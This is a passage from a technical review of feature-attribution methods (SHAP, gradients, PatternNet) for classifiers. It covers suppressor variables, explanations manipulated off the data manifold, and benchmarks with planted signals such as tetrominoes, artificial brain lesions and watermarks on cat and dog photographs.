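Partial dependence has the same problem. To find the effect of x₂, it sets x₂ to a chosen value in every example, leaves x₁ unchanged, and averages the outputs. This pairs values of x₁ and x₂ that seldom occur together, and the average output falls by 1.01 for each unit of x₂. A marginal plot averages the outputs of only the examples that already have that value of x₂. Their average x₁ is r x₂, which cancels the −r x₂ in the score, so the plot is flat.

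Permutation importance and pixel flipping measure how much the model's error grows without a feature. The mean squared error between f and the label is 0.288 with both features intact. Pixel flipping removes x₂, which in a linear model is the same as setting its weight to zero. The noise in x₁ then stays in the score, and the error rises by 0.512, to 0.8. Permutation importance is twice that increase, because shuffling x₂ also adds noise from other examples. Researchers often use pixel flipping to judge whether other attribution methods are faithful to a model. In this problem, that test would score a method higher for giving importance to the suppressor.

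SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. For two features, the score of x₂ is

½[v(x₂) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₁)],

where v is the expected output when only the listed features are known. The marginal version fills in an unknown feature with random values regardless of the known one, and in this problem it gives the same result as partial dependence. The conditional version uses only values that fit the known feature. Learning x₂ alone then leaves the expected output at zero, so the first bracket is zero. But if x₁ is already known to be 2, learning that x₂ is 1 lowers the expected output from 1.35 to 0.99, and x₂ gets half of that change. This is the collider effect described earlier. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and collider bias as two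 descriptions of the same thing.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. The shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to the weight vector, from (2, 1) to about (1.51, 1.49), so it changes the suppressor, x₂, slightly more than the feature with the signal. Changing x₂ would affect the classifier's output but not the true label.

The last row of the table depends on the method of calculation. R², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains, is a sum with one term per feature, and each term is proportional to the feature's covariance with the target. That covariance is zero for x₂, so its term is zero. But if we retrain the model for every subset of features, R² is 0.56 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 0.78 with both. The Shapley value of x₂ is then half the increase from 0.56 to 0.78, or 0.11.

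Wilming and colleagues say these methods give x₂ a score of zero because they use the correlations in the data, while many of the others use only the model. But conditional SHAP and the retrained version of R² also use the correlations, and they still give x₂ a non-zero score because they count what it contributes once x₁ is known, which is the only way a suppressor contributes. Non-zero scores can accurately describe the classifier, which does depend on x₂, but they don't show that x₂ is associated with the label.

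Removing the correlations between features before training does not reliably avoid the problem. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this approach in the same kind of two-feature problem. Whitening replaces the features with mixtures that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so a linear model's weights on them are proportional to its activation pattern. But the weights depend on which mixtures are used. The most common symmetric form of whitening keeps each new feature as close as possible to an old one. The new x₂ then contains some of x₁, so it still gets a weight −0.39 times that of the new x₁. If we instead keep x₂ as it is and subtract from x₁ whatever x₂ predicts, x₂ gets a weight of zero. But we could only choose that order if we already knew which feature was the suppressor.

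### A nonlinear example

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives an example with three features, where s₁ and s₂ now stand for two signals and d is a distractor:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The three sources are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and both signals have a variance of 1. The label is 1 if the signals have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. We could think of d as a heartbeat that reaches two electrodes with opposite polarity, while a third electrode records nothing else. The sign of the score

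f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

always gives the right label. Differentiating f with respect to each feature gives the gradient:

for x₁: x₂ + x₃ = s₂

for x₂: x₁ − x₃ = s₁

for x₃: −(x₂ + x₃) + (x₁ − x₃) = x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ = s₁ − s₂

The entry for x₃ is zero only if the two signals are equal. If they have opposite signs, its size is the sum of the sizes of the other two entries. The pure heartbeat channel therefore has the largest gradient for every input with the label −1, or half of all inputs. Its average absolute gradient over the whole dataset is 1.13, compared with 0.80 for each of the other channels.

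Suppose s₁ = 1, s₂ = −2 and d = 3, so that the features are 4, −5 and 3. The score is −2 and the gradient is (−2, 1, 3). SmoothGrad would also give (−2, 1, 3), because each entry of this gradient is a weighted sum of the features, so the added noise averages out. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give −4, −2.5 and 4.5. These add up to the score, as they should, but the heartbeat channel again has the largest attribution.

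*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also found that LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values) gave x₃ substantial scores in a simulation with 2,500 examples. A local version of the activation pattern gives x₃ a score of zero.

Univariate tests also fail on this kind of problem. They would correctly give x₃ a score of zero, but they would also give zero to x₁ and x₂. *cc-Shapley* makes this objection to one-feature measures in general, but accepts that they do not give importance to features unrelated to the target.

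### Gradients are local and can vanish

Gradients also have problems unrelated to suppressors. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. This happens wherever the output has levelled off, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls it saturation.

For example, applying tanh(2f) to the score f in the three-feature problem gives an output between −1 and 1 that is nearly flat when f is far from zero. For the input above, where f = −2, the output is −0.999 and the gradient shrinks to (−0.005, 0.003, 0.008). If f were −0.1, the factor that multiplies the gradient of f would be about 700 times larger. A map that averages absolute gradients over a dataset can therefore mostly reflect borderline cases rather than inputs that are easy to classify.

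Integrated gradients largely avoid saturation because the path from the baseline passes through the region where the output changes. For this input, the scores become −2, −1.25 and 2.25, which sum to the output of about −1. But the suppressor's share is as large as before, so avoiding saturation does not solve the suppression problem.

A gradient for one image can also highlight places that contain the signal only in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this feature leakage. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, they built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image has a top and a bottom block and only one of them contains the signal. When the signal was in the bottom block, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the top block. The researchers proved that feature leakage happens in a simplified version of the problem, for networks with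 one extremely wide hidden layer.

A linear model is an extreme example of why this can happen. It has the same gradient for every image, so if it uses both blocks, the gradient map must highlight both every time. The pixels in BlockMNIST's top block are associated with the label across the dataset, so the block isn't a suppressor. The map is misleading only if someone takes it to show where the signal is in a particular image.

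### Directions in which the data never vary

Suppose a corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Training changes the pixel's weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so the weight stays at its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The weight has no effect on any prediction, but it appears in the gradient map.

The same can happen with combinations of features. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static. Only a few directions of change from any one image lead to another natural-looking image. Training examples directly constrain how the output changes in those directions, but not in the others.

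Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans. The classifier uses gender, coded as 1 or −1, and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it discriminates heavily. The bank then adds taxes as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income, so

0.4 × income − taxes = 0

for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision, but it changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1,000). The gradient now suggests that the decision is almost entirely about money.

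Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the data vary in only d out of D directions, then for almost any target map, there is a classifier that gives the same outputs as the original on all the data but whose gradients, after suitable scaling, match the target with an average squared error of at most d/D. They also trained image classifiers whose maps resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

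To fix this, they keep only the part of the gradient along directions in which the data vary. For the loan example, this gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both versions of the classifier, and gender is again the largest entry. With images, researchers have to estimate these directions from neighbouring examples or with another network, which took 48 hours on four graphics processors for one dataset of small pictures.

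This projection doesn't remove suppressors. In the heartbeat example, the signal and the heartbeat vary independently, so the two channels vary in every direction of the plane and the projection leaves the weights at 1 and −1. The same is true of the three-feature example. In a linear model, an activation pattern deals with both problems because it depends only on the outputs and the data, so it would be identical for the bank's two classifiers.

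Classifiers with several classes leave the gradient undetermined in another way. Such a network computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two logits are x₁ and −x₁, adding 5x₂ to both changes their gradients from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 5) and (−1, 5), although x₂ has no influence on the decision. Many saliency maps use the gradient of a single logit. The gradient of a difference between two logits, or of a probability, doesn't have this ambiguity.

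Gradient maps of ordinary networks often look sensible, which is surprising if gradients can be so arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also acts as a rough model of what inputs of its class look like. Its gradient would then show how to make an image more typical of the class, but not necessarily what separates that class from the others.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that made this implicit model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured the accuracy that remained. Networks with a better implicit model had more useful gradients by this test, and these gradients even identified the unimportant pixels for an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. So a gradient map can do well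 in such a test because it reflects what the pictures look like, even if it comes from a different model. The terms that improved the implicit model also lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% with one term and to 76.6% with another.

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a gradient lies along the directions in which the data vary. They used a network to generate 1,024-pixel images of digits that vary in exactly 10 directions, then trained classifiers on them. The table shows the length of each attribution's component along these directions, divided by the attribution's total length.

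| Attribution | Fraction along the data |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 0.1 |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input, ordinary training | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to mislead it. The ordinary gradient has a fraction of 0.31 of its length along the data, far more than chance would predict, but about 90% of its squared length is still in directions along which real images don't vary. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. During ordinary training, the fraction rose quickly at first and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also proved that a classifier can make no errors while its gradients are at right angles to the data for almost half of the inputs.

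People seem to prefer maps that align with the data. Participants asked which map better highlighted the object in a photograph chose gradient × input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. But a random map confined to the data's directions also looks structured, even though it contains no information about the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the data as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

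More recent work suggests that training constrains these directions more than the theorems require. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that, as an image network trains, its gradients with respect to hidden activations come to lie mostly along the main directions in which those activations vary. This doesn't contradict the results for digits, because Bordt and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They counted only the changes possible from one particular image, while the 2026 study measures variation across the whole dataset.

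*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question inside language models. It examines the J-lens, a recent method that averages the gradients from a hidden layer to the final layer over many texts and uses the average to translate a hidden state into words. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the part of this average that comes from off-data directions could take any value without changing the model's outputs on the data.

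Mackey and colleagues expected that removing the off-data part of the gradients would improve the translation, but it made the results substantially worse in the three language models they tested. In the later layers, the on-data parts have different directions for different texts and partly cancel when averaged, so much of the useful information is in the off-data part. They think the off-data part is informative because training favours simple functions, which tend to behave sensibly a little way beyond the data. However, two models that give identical outputs on all the data could still have different off-data gradients.

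## Tests on data where the location of the signal is known

The formulas for a suppressor's score cover two or three features. To find out how attribution maps behave for networks trained on images with thousands of pixels, researchers have to compare the maps with the signal's true location, which is seldom known in real data. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, cites 21 studies that supported their maps mainly with intuition, hypotheses and earlier findings. But a map can match expectations for the wrong reason, or contradict them because the signal is somewhere researchers didn't expect.

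Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) argue in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* that the regions experts mark as important are not a stable standard for judging explanation maps. People often use machine learning in medicine to find patterns that experts have missed, so a correct map could score lower for highlighting one. Experts can also be wrong, and confounders and suppressors can mislead them. Pixel flipping doesn't solve the problem, because it gives maps higher scores for highlighting suppressors.

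Researchers can plant a signal by generating or altering images so that they know which pixels depend on the class. They then train a classifier on these images and check whether the map highlights those pixels. However, the results may not carry over to real problems.

### Scoring a map against a known answer

Researchers usually take the absolute value of each importance and then apply one or more of these scores:

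- **Precision.** If k pixels contain the signal, take the k pixels with the highest importance and count what fraction of them contain it.
- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random pixel with the signal has a higher importance than a random pixel without it. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Earth mover's distance.** Treat the importance as a pile of earth and find the cheapest way to move it onto the true region, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance. Dividing by the largest possible distance and subtracting from 1 gives a score where 1 is perfect.
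- **Share outside.** Divide the importance outside the true region by the total importance.

Here is an invented example with five pixels in a row, where only the first two contain the signal.

| Importance of the five pixels | Precision | AUROC | Earth mover's score | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0, 0, 4 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 5, 1, 4, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 9, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 10% |

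Precision is the same for all three maps. Only the earth mover's score improves when the stray importance moves closer to the true region, as it does in the second row. The map in the third row nearly ignores the second pixel, which would be right if the model did not use it. This map has the worst AUROC but the lowest share outside. A network may well solve a task with only some of the informative pixels, so the share outside is the fairest of these scores for judging whether a map highlights pixels without the signal.

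### Linear images with a distractor

Wilming and colleagues adapted the 64-channel simulation of Haufe and colleagues by treating its grid as an 8 × 8-pixel image. The signal was again in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper corners. The researchers varied the signal's share from 0 to 8% and split the rest equally between the distractor and correlated noise. For each share, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset, and kept the other 200 for testing.

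When the data contained no signal, every map scored at chance, as expected. With 8% signal, the classifiers were almost always right, but many of the maps were still poor. The median AUROC of LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal, than to the upper right, which contained only the distractor. The maps got worse when the researchers removed the signal from the lower left, because the classifier then had to rely more on the distractor to remove interference from the upper left.

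Some of the weakest methods highlight only a few pixels, which lowers their AUROC. Wilming and colleagues therefore also measured precision among the highest-scoring pixels, setting the threshold so that at least 90% of the signal-free pixels scored below it. The gaps between methods shrank, but the ranking was similar.

Activation patterns scored almost perfectly. The test's definition of importance favours them, because it counts a pixel as important only if the pixel is associated with the class, and patterns measure that association here. Someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses would not consider it a mistake to assign importance to the upper right corner.

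### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Linear problems do not need deep networks. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, therefore built harder tasks from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes of the game Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the classifier has to sort them into two classes:

- In the linear task, one class has a T shape near the top left and the other has an L shape near the bottom right, added to the background.
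- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the XOR task, every image has both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.
- In the moved-or-rotated task, a single T or L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

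In the XOR task, no single pixel is associated with the class, because each shape is bright half the time in both classes. The benchmark still counts the pixels of both shapes as important, since the class depends on them jointly. This is sensible, but it departs from the rule that each important feature must be associated with the target on its own.

The background is white noise (every pixel is independent), noise smoothed over about 10 pixels, or a photograph. Smoothing turns the background pixels next to a shape into suppressors, which contain no information about the class but can be used to estimate much of the noise in the shape's neighbouring pixels. The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they did this. In the linear task, logistic regression was 89.7% accurate on white noise, where the signal had a weight of 0.03 in the mixture, and 100% accurate on smoothed noise, even though the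 signal's weight was only 0.02.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. For comparison, they made four maps without using a classifier: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge filters. One of these, the Laplace filter, compares each pixel with its neighbours and responds strongly where brightness changes abruptly.

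No method was best overall. In most cases the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The difference was clearest in the moved-or-rotated task, in the share of importance that fell outside the shape. Suppressors are the likely reason, but the shapes in that task may also have been harder to pick out, because the signal had a lower weight on smoothed noise (0.375) than on white noise (0.575).

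The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR and moved-or-rotated tasks on smoothed noise. Both networks were right at least 99.5% of the time in these tasks, so classifier errors don't explain the result. The filter does well because the shapes have fairly sharp edges and the smoothed background has none. Clark and colleagues advise taking the moved-or-rotated results "with a pinch of salt", because the networks needed a strong signal to learn this task, which made the shapes unusually conspicuous.

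The study mostly used default settings, and a method might do better with others. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* tested this by tuning every method's settings on separate images where the signal's location was known, which users with real data cannot do. In the moved-or-rotated task on smoothed noise, the best attribution method was still no better than the edge filters. The filters failed in the brain scans shown in the paper, where the planted regions lack clear edges.

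*EXACT* (2024) presents a platform that uses the tetromino datasets to benchmark attribution methods.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues planted their signals in real images. They took brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five white spots to each slice, similar to the small lesions that become common with age. In one class the spots are round and in the other they are irregular. The researchers measured roundness as

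4π × area / perimeter²,

which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Every classifier was a VGG-16, a standard image network. Half of the networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The others started from weights learned by telling women from men in brain scans without lesions. The researchers then retrained one to five of each network's five blocks of layers on the lesion task and left the rest unchanged. They measured the precision of seven attribution methods on 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly.

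The networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate than those pretrained on brain scans, but their maps were often worse. With every method, their maps were worse when only one or two blocks had been retrained. With Deconvolution, the most important pixels formed a regular grid over the whole brain. More accurate networks generally had better maps, so Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy. The networks pretrained on brain scans then had better maps with every method.

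The quality of the maps also ranged from very good to very poor between slices, even when the network was accurate overall and had classified all of these slices correctly. A clinician therefore can't tell from the network's accuracy whether one patient's map is good.

High precision is hard to interpret in this study. Both classes have lesions in random places, and the classes differ only in the shape of the lesions. A method that highlighted every bright spot would score well without reflecting anything the network had learned about shape.

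### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The edge filters did well, so attribution maps may highlight whatever stands out in an image. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the test images the same and changing what the networks had learned about one part of them.

They started from a well-known 2019 example, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared mainly in pictures of one class. Nobody had checked whether the method would also have highlighted the watermark if the classifier had learned nothing from it, but many researchers took the result as proof that such maps can expose a classifier's shortcuts.

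Clark and colleagues used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a translucent white logo with text that covers about 12% of the image. They made three versions of the dataset:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- In the third version, no image has it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUROC, which here is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

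| Training data | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer indicated the class. The networks trained on balanced data did equally well on every test set.

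The researchers then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both with five attribution methods. Two of these are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, which divide the score among units by different rules. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients, and Deconvolution passes only positive values back through the network. For each map, Clark and colleagues calculated the

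relative importance = average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area / average importance of a pixel in the whole image.

If the maps show what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks that used the watermark as a clue. For those networks, it should also be high when the watermark is missing, because the watermark's absence from its usual place is as informative as its presence. The table shows the averages for cat pictures, and the last column gives the range across the three kinds of training.

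| Map | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Same pictures without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
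| The image itself (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Neither prediction came true. The watermark scored high for every kind of network, and highest for networks trained on images without watermarks. In images without the watermark, the same area got roughly average importance, even for networks that had learned to detect a watermark there. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

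To compare the two influences, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each one explains.

| Method | Watermark in the test image or not | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced training or no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 10% |
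| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 17% |

The first column combines all three kinds of training. Combining only two at a time gave values from 42% to 72%. The second column concerns whether the watermark had been informative, which is what someone looking for a shortcut wants to know, and it never exceeds 3%. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction for every method, but it is far too small for anyone to tell from a single map whether a network uses the watermark as a clue.

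Suppression does not explain the pattern well. A network trained on balanced data could have learned to use parts of the watermark to remove it from the animal underneath, but a network that had never seen a watermark could not. Yet the maps gave the watermark more importance for the second network. The study therefore suggests that maps can also mislead by giving high scores to conspicuous parts of an image, whatever their relation to the class.

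Watermarks did affect the output of the networks trained without them, however, lowering their AUROC on balanced images from 0.90 to 0.87. A high score for these networks could therefore fairly describe the watermark's influence, though not a learned association.

Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the networks. Suppose two pixels in the watermark contribute +3 and +3 to the "dog" score in one network, and +3 and −3 in another. The watermark raises the score in the first network and has no overall effect on it in the second, but the absolute values are identical. Signed maps might therefore separate confounded from balanced training better than the absolute maps did. The results still apply to common practice, because many published maps also show absolute values.

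### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

A white watermark adds edges and makes pixels brighter. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 meant brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks learned the task equally well, but a bright watermark now consisted of small numbers.

With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area for all three kinds of networks. With integrated gradients, it lowered the importance after confounded and balanced training but made no visible difference after training without watermarks. The importance fell even for the confounded networks, which still relied on the watermark. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the importance, as it does for an edge filter, which responds equally to both encodings.

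The formula for integrated gradients in a linear model, wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ), helps to explain the reversal. Suppose a bright pixel has a value of 0.9, a weight of 1 and a baseline of 0, so its score is 0.9. After inversion the pixel's value is 0.1, and a model with a weight of −1 makes the same decisions, but the score is now −0.1. Its absolute value is nine times smaller because a baseline of zero, which used to mean black, now means white. So part of this method's apparent tendency to highlight conspicuous regions comes from the choice of baseline. A different baseline could change the result, but pixels of some other colour would then score low.

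In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline version, every picture had the same distribution of lightness.

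The networks trained on the confounded version relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 on balanced ones. Darkness was as good a clue as brightness for these networks, so a map of what they had learned should give the lightness channel more importance in both darkened and brightened images. Instead, after all three kinds of training, four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright images and less in dark ones.

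Deconvolution was the exception, and it behaved as one would want. After confounded training, it gave the lightness channel slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and after the other two kinds of training it showed no noticeable difference. But it hardly distinguished confounded from balanced training in the watermark experiment, so this result is not a reason to trust it in general.

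### Evidence that maps depend on the trained network

The 2026 study's discussion describes the maps as largely independent of the model, which is too strong as a general statement. In the study's own data, whether a network had seen watermarks in training explained up to 33% of the variation in relative importance. LRP-αβ gave the watermark an average score of 2.11 after confounded training and 1.77 after balanced training. In the lightness experiment, the gap between bright and dark pictures was wider after confounded training, again most clearly for LRP-αβ.

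The other benchmarks also show that maps depend on the network and not only on the image. Oliveira and colleagues got better maps of the same slices from networks pretrained on brain scans. In the tetromino tasks, two networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps of the same images. Anders and colleagues trained classifiers whose maps showed the number 42 for every image.

Earlier tests with random networks also gave mixed results. According to Wilming and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some, but not all, attribution methods highlight similar features, often edges, in a trained network and in one with random weights.

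So the maps depend on the network, but they don't reliably separate informative regions from uninformative ones. For a suspected shortcut, the accuracy table in the watermark study is better evidence than any of the maps. Testing a classifier on pictures where the watermark no longer goes with the class shows directly whether the classifier relies on the watermark, but someone has to suspect the watermark first.

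### Objections to planted signals

Planted signals tend to stand out, which can bias a benchmark in either direction. Clark and colleagues point out that artificial lesions may make attribution methods look better than they are, because a method that tends to highlight bright spots will find them. They call for benchmarks where the signal blends into the background. Their own watermark is conspicuous but often irrelevant, so it may instead make the methods look worse than they would on less striking features.

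The watermark study also didn't control the rest of the picture. A relative importance of 2 means twice the importance of the average pixel, and most pixels may be unimportant background. The researchers acknowledge that the animals may get as much importance as the watermark or more. The study therefore shows that the maps respond to an irrelevant watermark, but not that they miss the animals.

Each benchmark used one to three types of classifier, most of them small by current standards. Almost all the tests use images. GECOBench, a 2025 benchmark, instead uses text in which the researchers controlled the gender of the words. Clark and colleagues cite it as further evidence that attribution methods highlight features outside the known location of the signal.

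It is also unclear how common strong suppressors are outside these datasets. Wilming and colleagues accept that their numbers do not hold universally and recommend that researchers run simulations with realistic data from their own field. Clark and colleagues warn that an unrealistic benchmark could lead someone to reject a method that is fit for its purpose. Haufe and colleagues still recommend using tests with known answers, alongside theory, to check whether a method meets a formal definition of a correct explanation.

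Stefan Haufe co-authored all four main studies in this section and the one that tuned the settings. The studies share a definition of the right answer, and the later ones reuse ideas and sometimes data from the earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Some independent work has reached similar results, such as the BlockMNIST experiments of Shah and colleagues, where gradients also highlighted the wrong block.

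## Activation patterns for nonlinear models

On the linear images with a distractor, activation patterns located the signal almost perfectly. We can apply the same formula to a neural network by calculating the covariance of each feature with the network's output. But covariance measures only the linear part of a relationship. In the three-feature example (x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d), the best score is s₁s₂, which has zero covariance with all three features, so the pattern would be (0, 0, 0). This correctly gives no importance to the heartbeat channel x₃, but it also gives none to the two channels that contain the signals.

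Researchers have therefore applied the idea to smaller pieces of the problem. PatternNet calculates a pattern for each unit of a network, PatternGAM for each curve in an additive model, and PatternLocal for the neighbourhood of a single input. Whitening instead removes the correlations between features before training.

### PatternNet: a pattern for every unit

A unit in a neural network is a small linear model. It computes a weighted sum y of its inputs, and many units then replace negative sums with zero. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, reasoned that a unit's weights mislead for the same reason as those of a linear classifier, because they have to cancel the noise that the inputs share. They recorded each unit's inputs x and weighted sum y on many training images, then calculated the unit's pattern with the usual formula:

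a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y).

To explain a classification, PatternNet runs the same backward pass as a gradient map but multiplies by each unit's pattern instead of its weights. This produces an image of the signal that the network supposedly detected. PatternAttribution multiplies by wⱼaⱼ, the weight times the pattern entry, which gives a heat map of each pixel's contribution to the class score.

Units that replace negative sums with zero need a refinement. Such a unit only has to cancel noise for the inputs that make its sum positive, so the noise it removes can differ between positive and negative sums. Kindermans and colleagues therefore calculate two patterns. The one for positive sums is

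a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]),

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive sum and E is the average over all inputs. The division scales the pattern so that applying the weights to it gives 1.

Suppose a single unit computes x₁ − x₂ on the two heartbeat channels. Its sum is positive in two rows of the table, where the channels are (4, 3) and (−2, −3). The sum is 1 in both rows and averages zero over all rows, so a₊ is the mean of those two rows, (1, 0). For the input (4, 3), gradient × input gives scores of 4 and −3, while PatternNet and PatternAttribution both give 1 and 0.

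PatternNet and PatternAttribution differ when a feature reflects the signal but has zero weight. In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.5, the weights were (1, 0) and the pattern was (1, 0.5). PatternNet would give x₂ half the score of x₁, and PatternAttribution would give it zero. For a single unit, PatternAttribution therefore gives an input a nonzero score only if the input is associated with the signal and the unit uses it.

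### Tests of PatternNet on photographs

Kindermans and colleagues tested their patterns on VGG-16 with photographs from ImageNet. Calculating all the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, producing each explanation takes no more computation than calculating a gradient.

The researchers first tested the estimates on single units. They subtracted the estimated signal from a unit's inputs and measured how well a weighted sum of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If little predictive information remains, the estimate has captured most of the signal. Estimates based on the weights did barely better than random directions, except in the first layer. The patterns did much better in every layer, and the two-part patterns did best in the last, fully connected layers.

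This is good evidence that the weights of a deep network are a poor guide to what its units detect. It is weaker evidence for the patterns, because the researchers derived them by optimising the same measure. The measure also can't rule out a useless answer, because if we call the entire input "signal", nothing remains from which to predict the output.

The second test evaluated whole maps. The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, replaced the patches with their average colour in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. PatternAttribution with two-part patterns did best by a large margin. Maps made with a single pattern per unit, the direct translation of the linear method, did worse than maps based on the weights. Because the test is a form of pixel flipping, highlighting suppressors can improve a map's score.

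*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that PatternNet and PatternAttribution later showed weaknesses on the tetromino benchmark. One possible reason is that each pattern describes a unit's own output, which need not be the signal that the whole network extracts. Suppose a network computes x₁ − x₂ in two steps:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₂

output = h₁ − 2h₂

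The output unit's pattern is (1, 0), so the backward pass continues only to h₁. But h₁ equals s + 2d, which is mostly heartbeat, and its pattern is (0.51, 0.49). PatternNet and PatternAttribution therefore both give the heartbeat channel nearly as much importance as the channel with the signal. This network computes the same function as the single unit, for which both methods gave the correct result. An ordinary activation pattern, calculated from the final output, would be (1, 0) in both cases.

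### PatternGAM: a pattern for every curve

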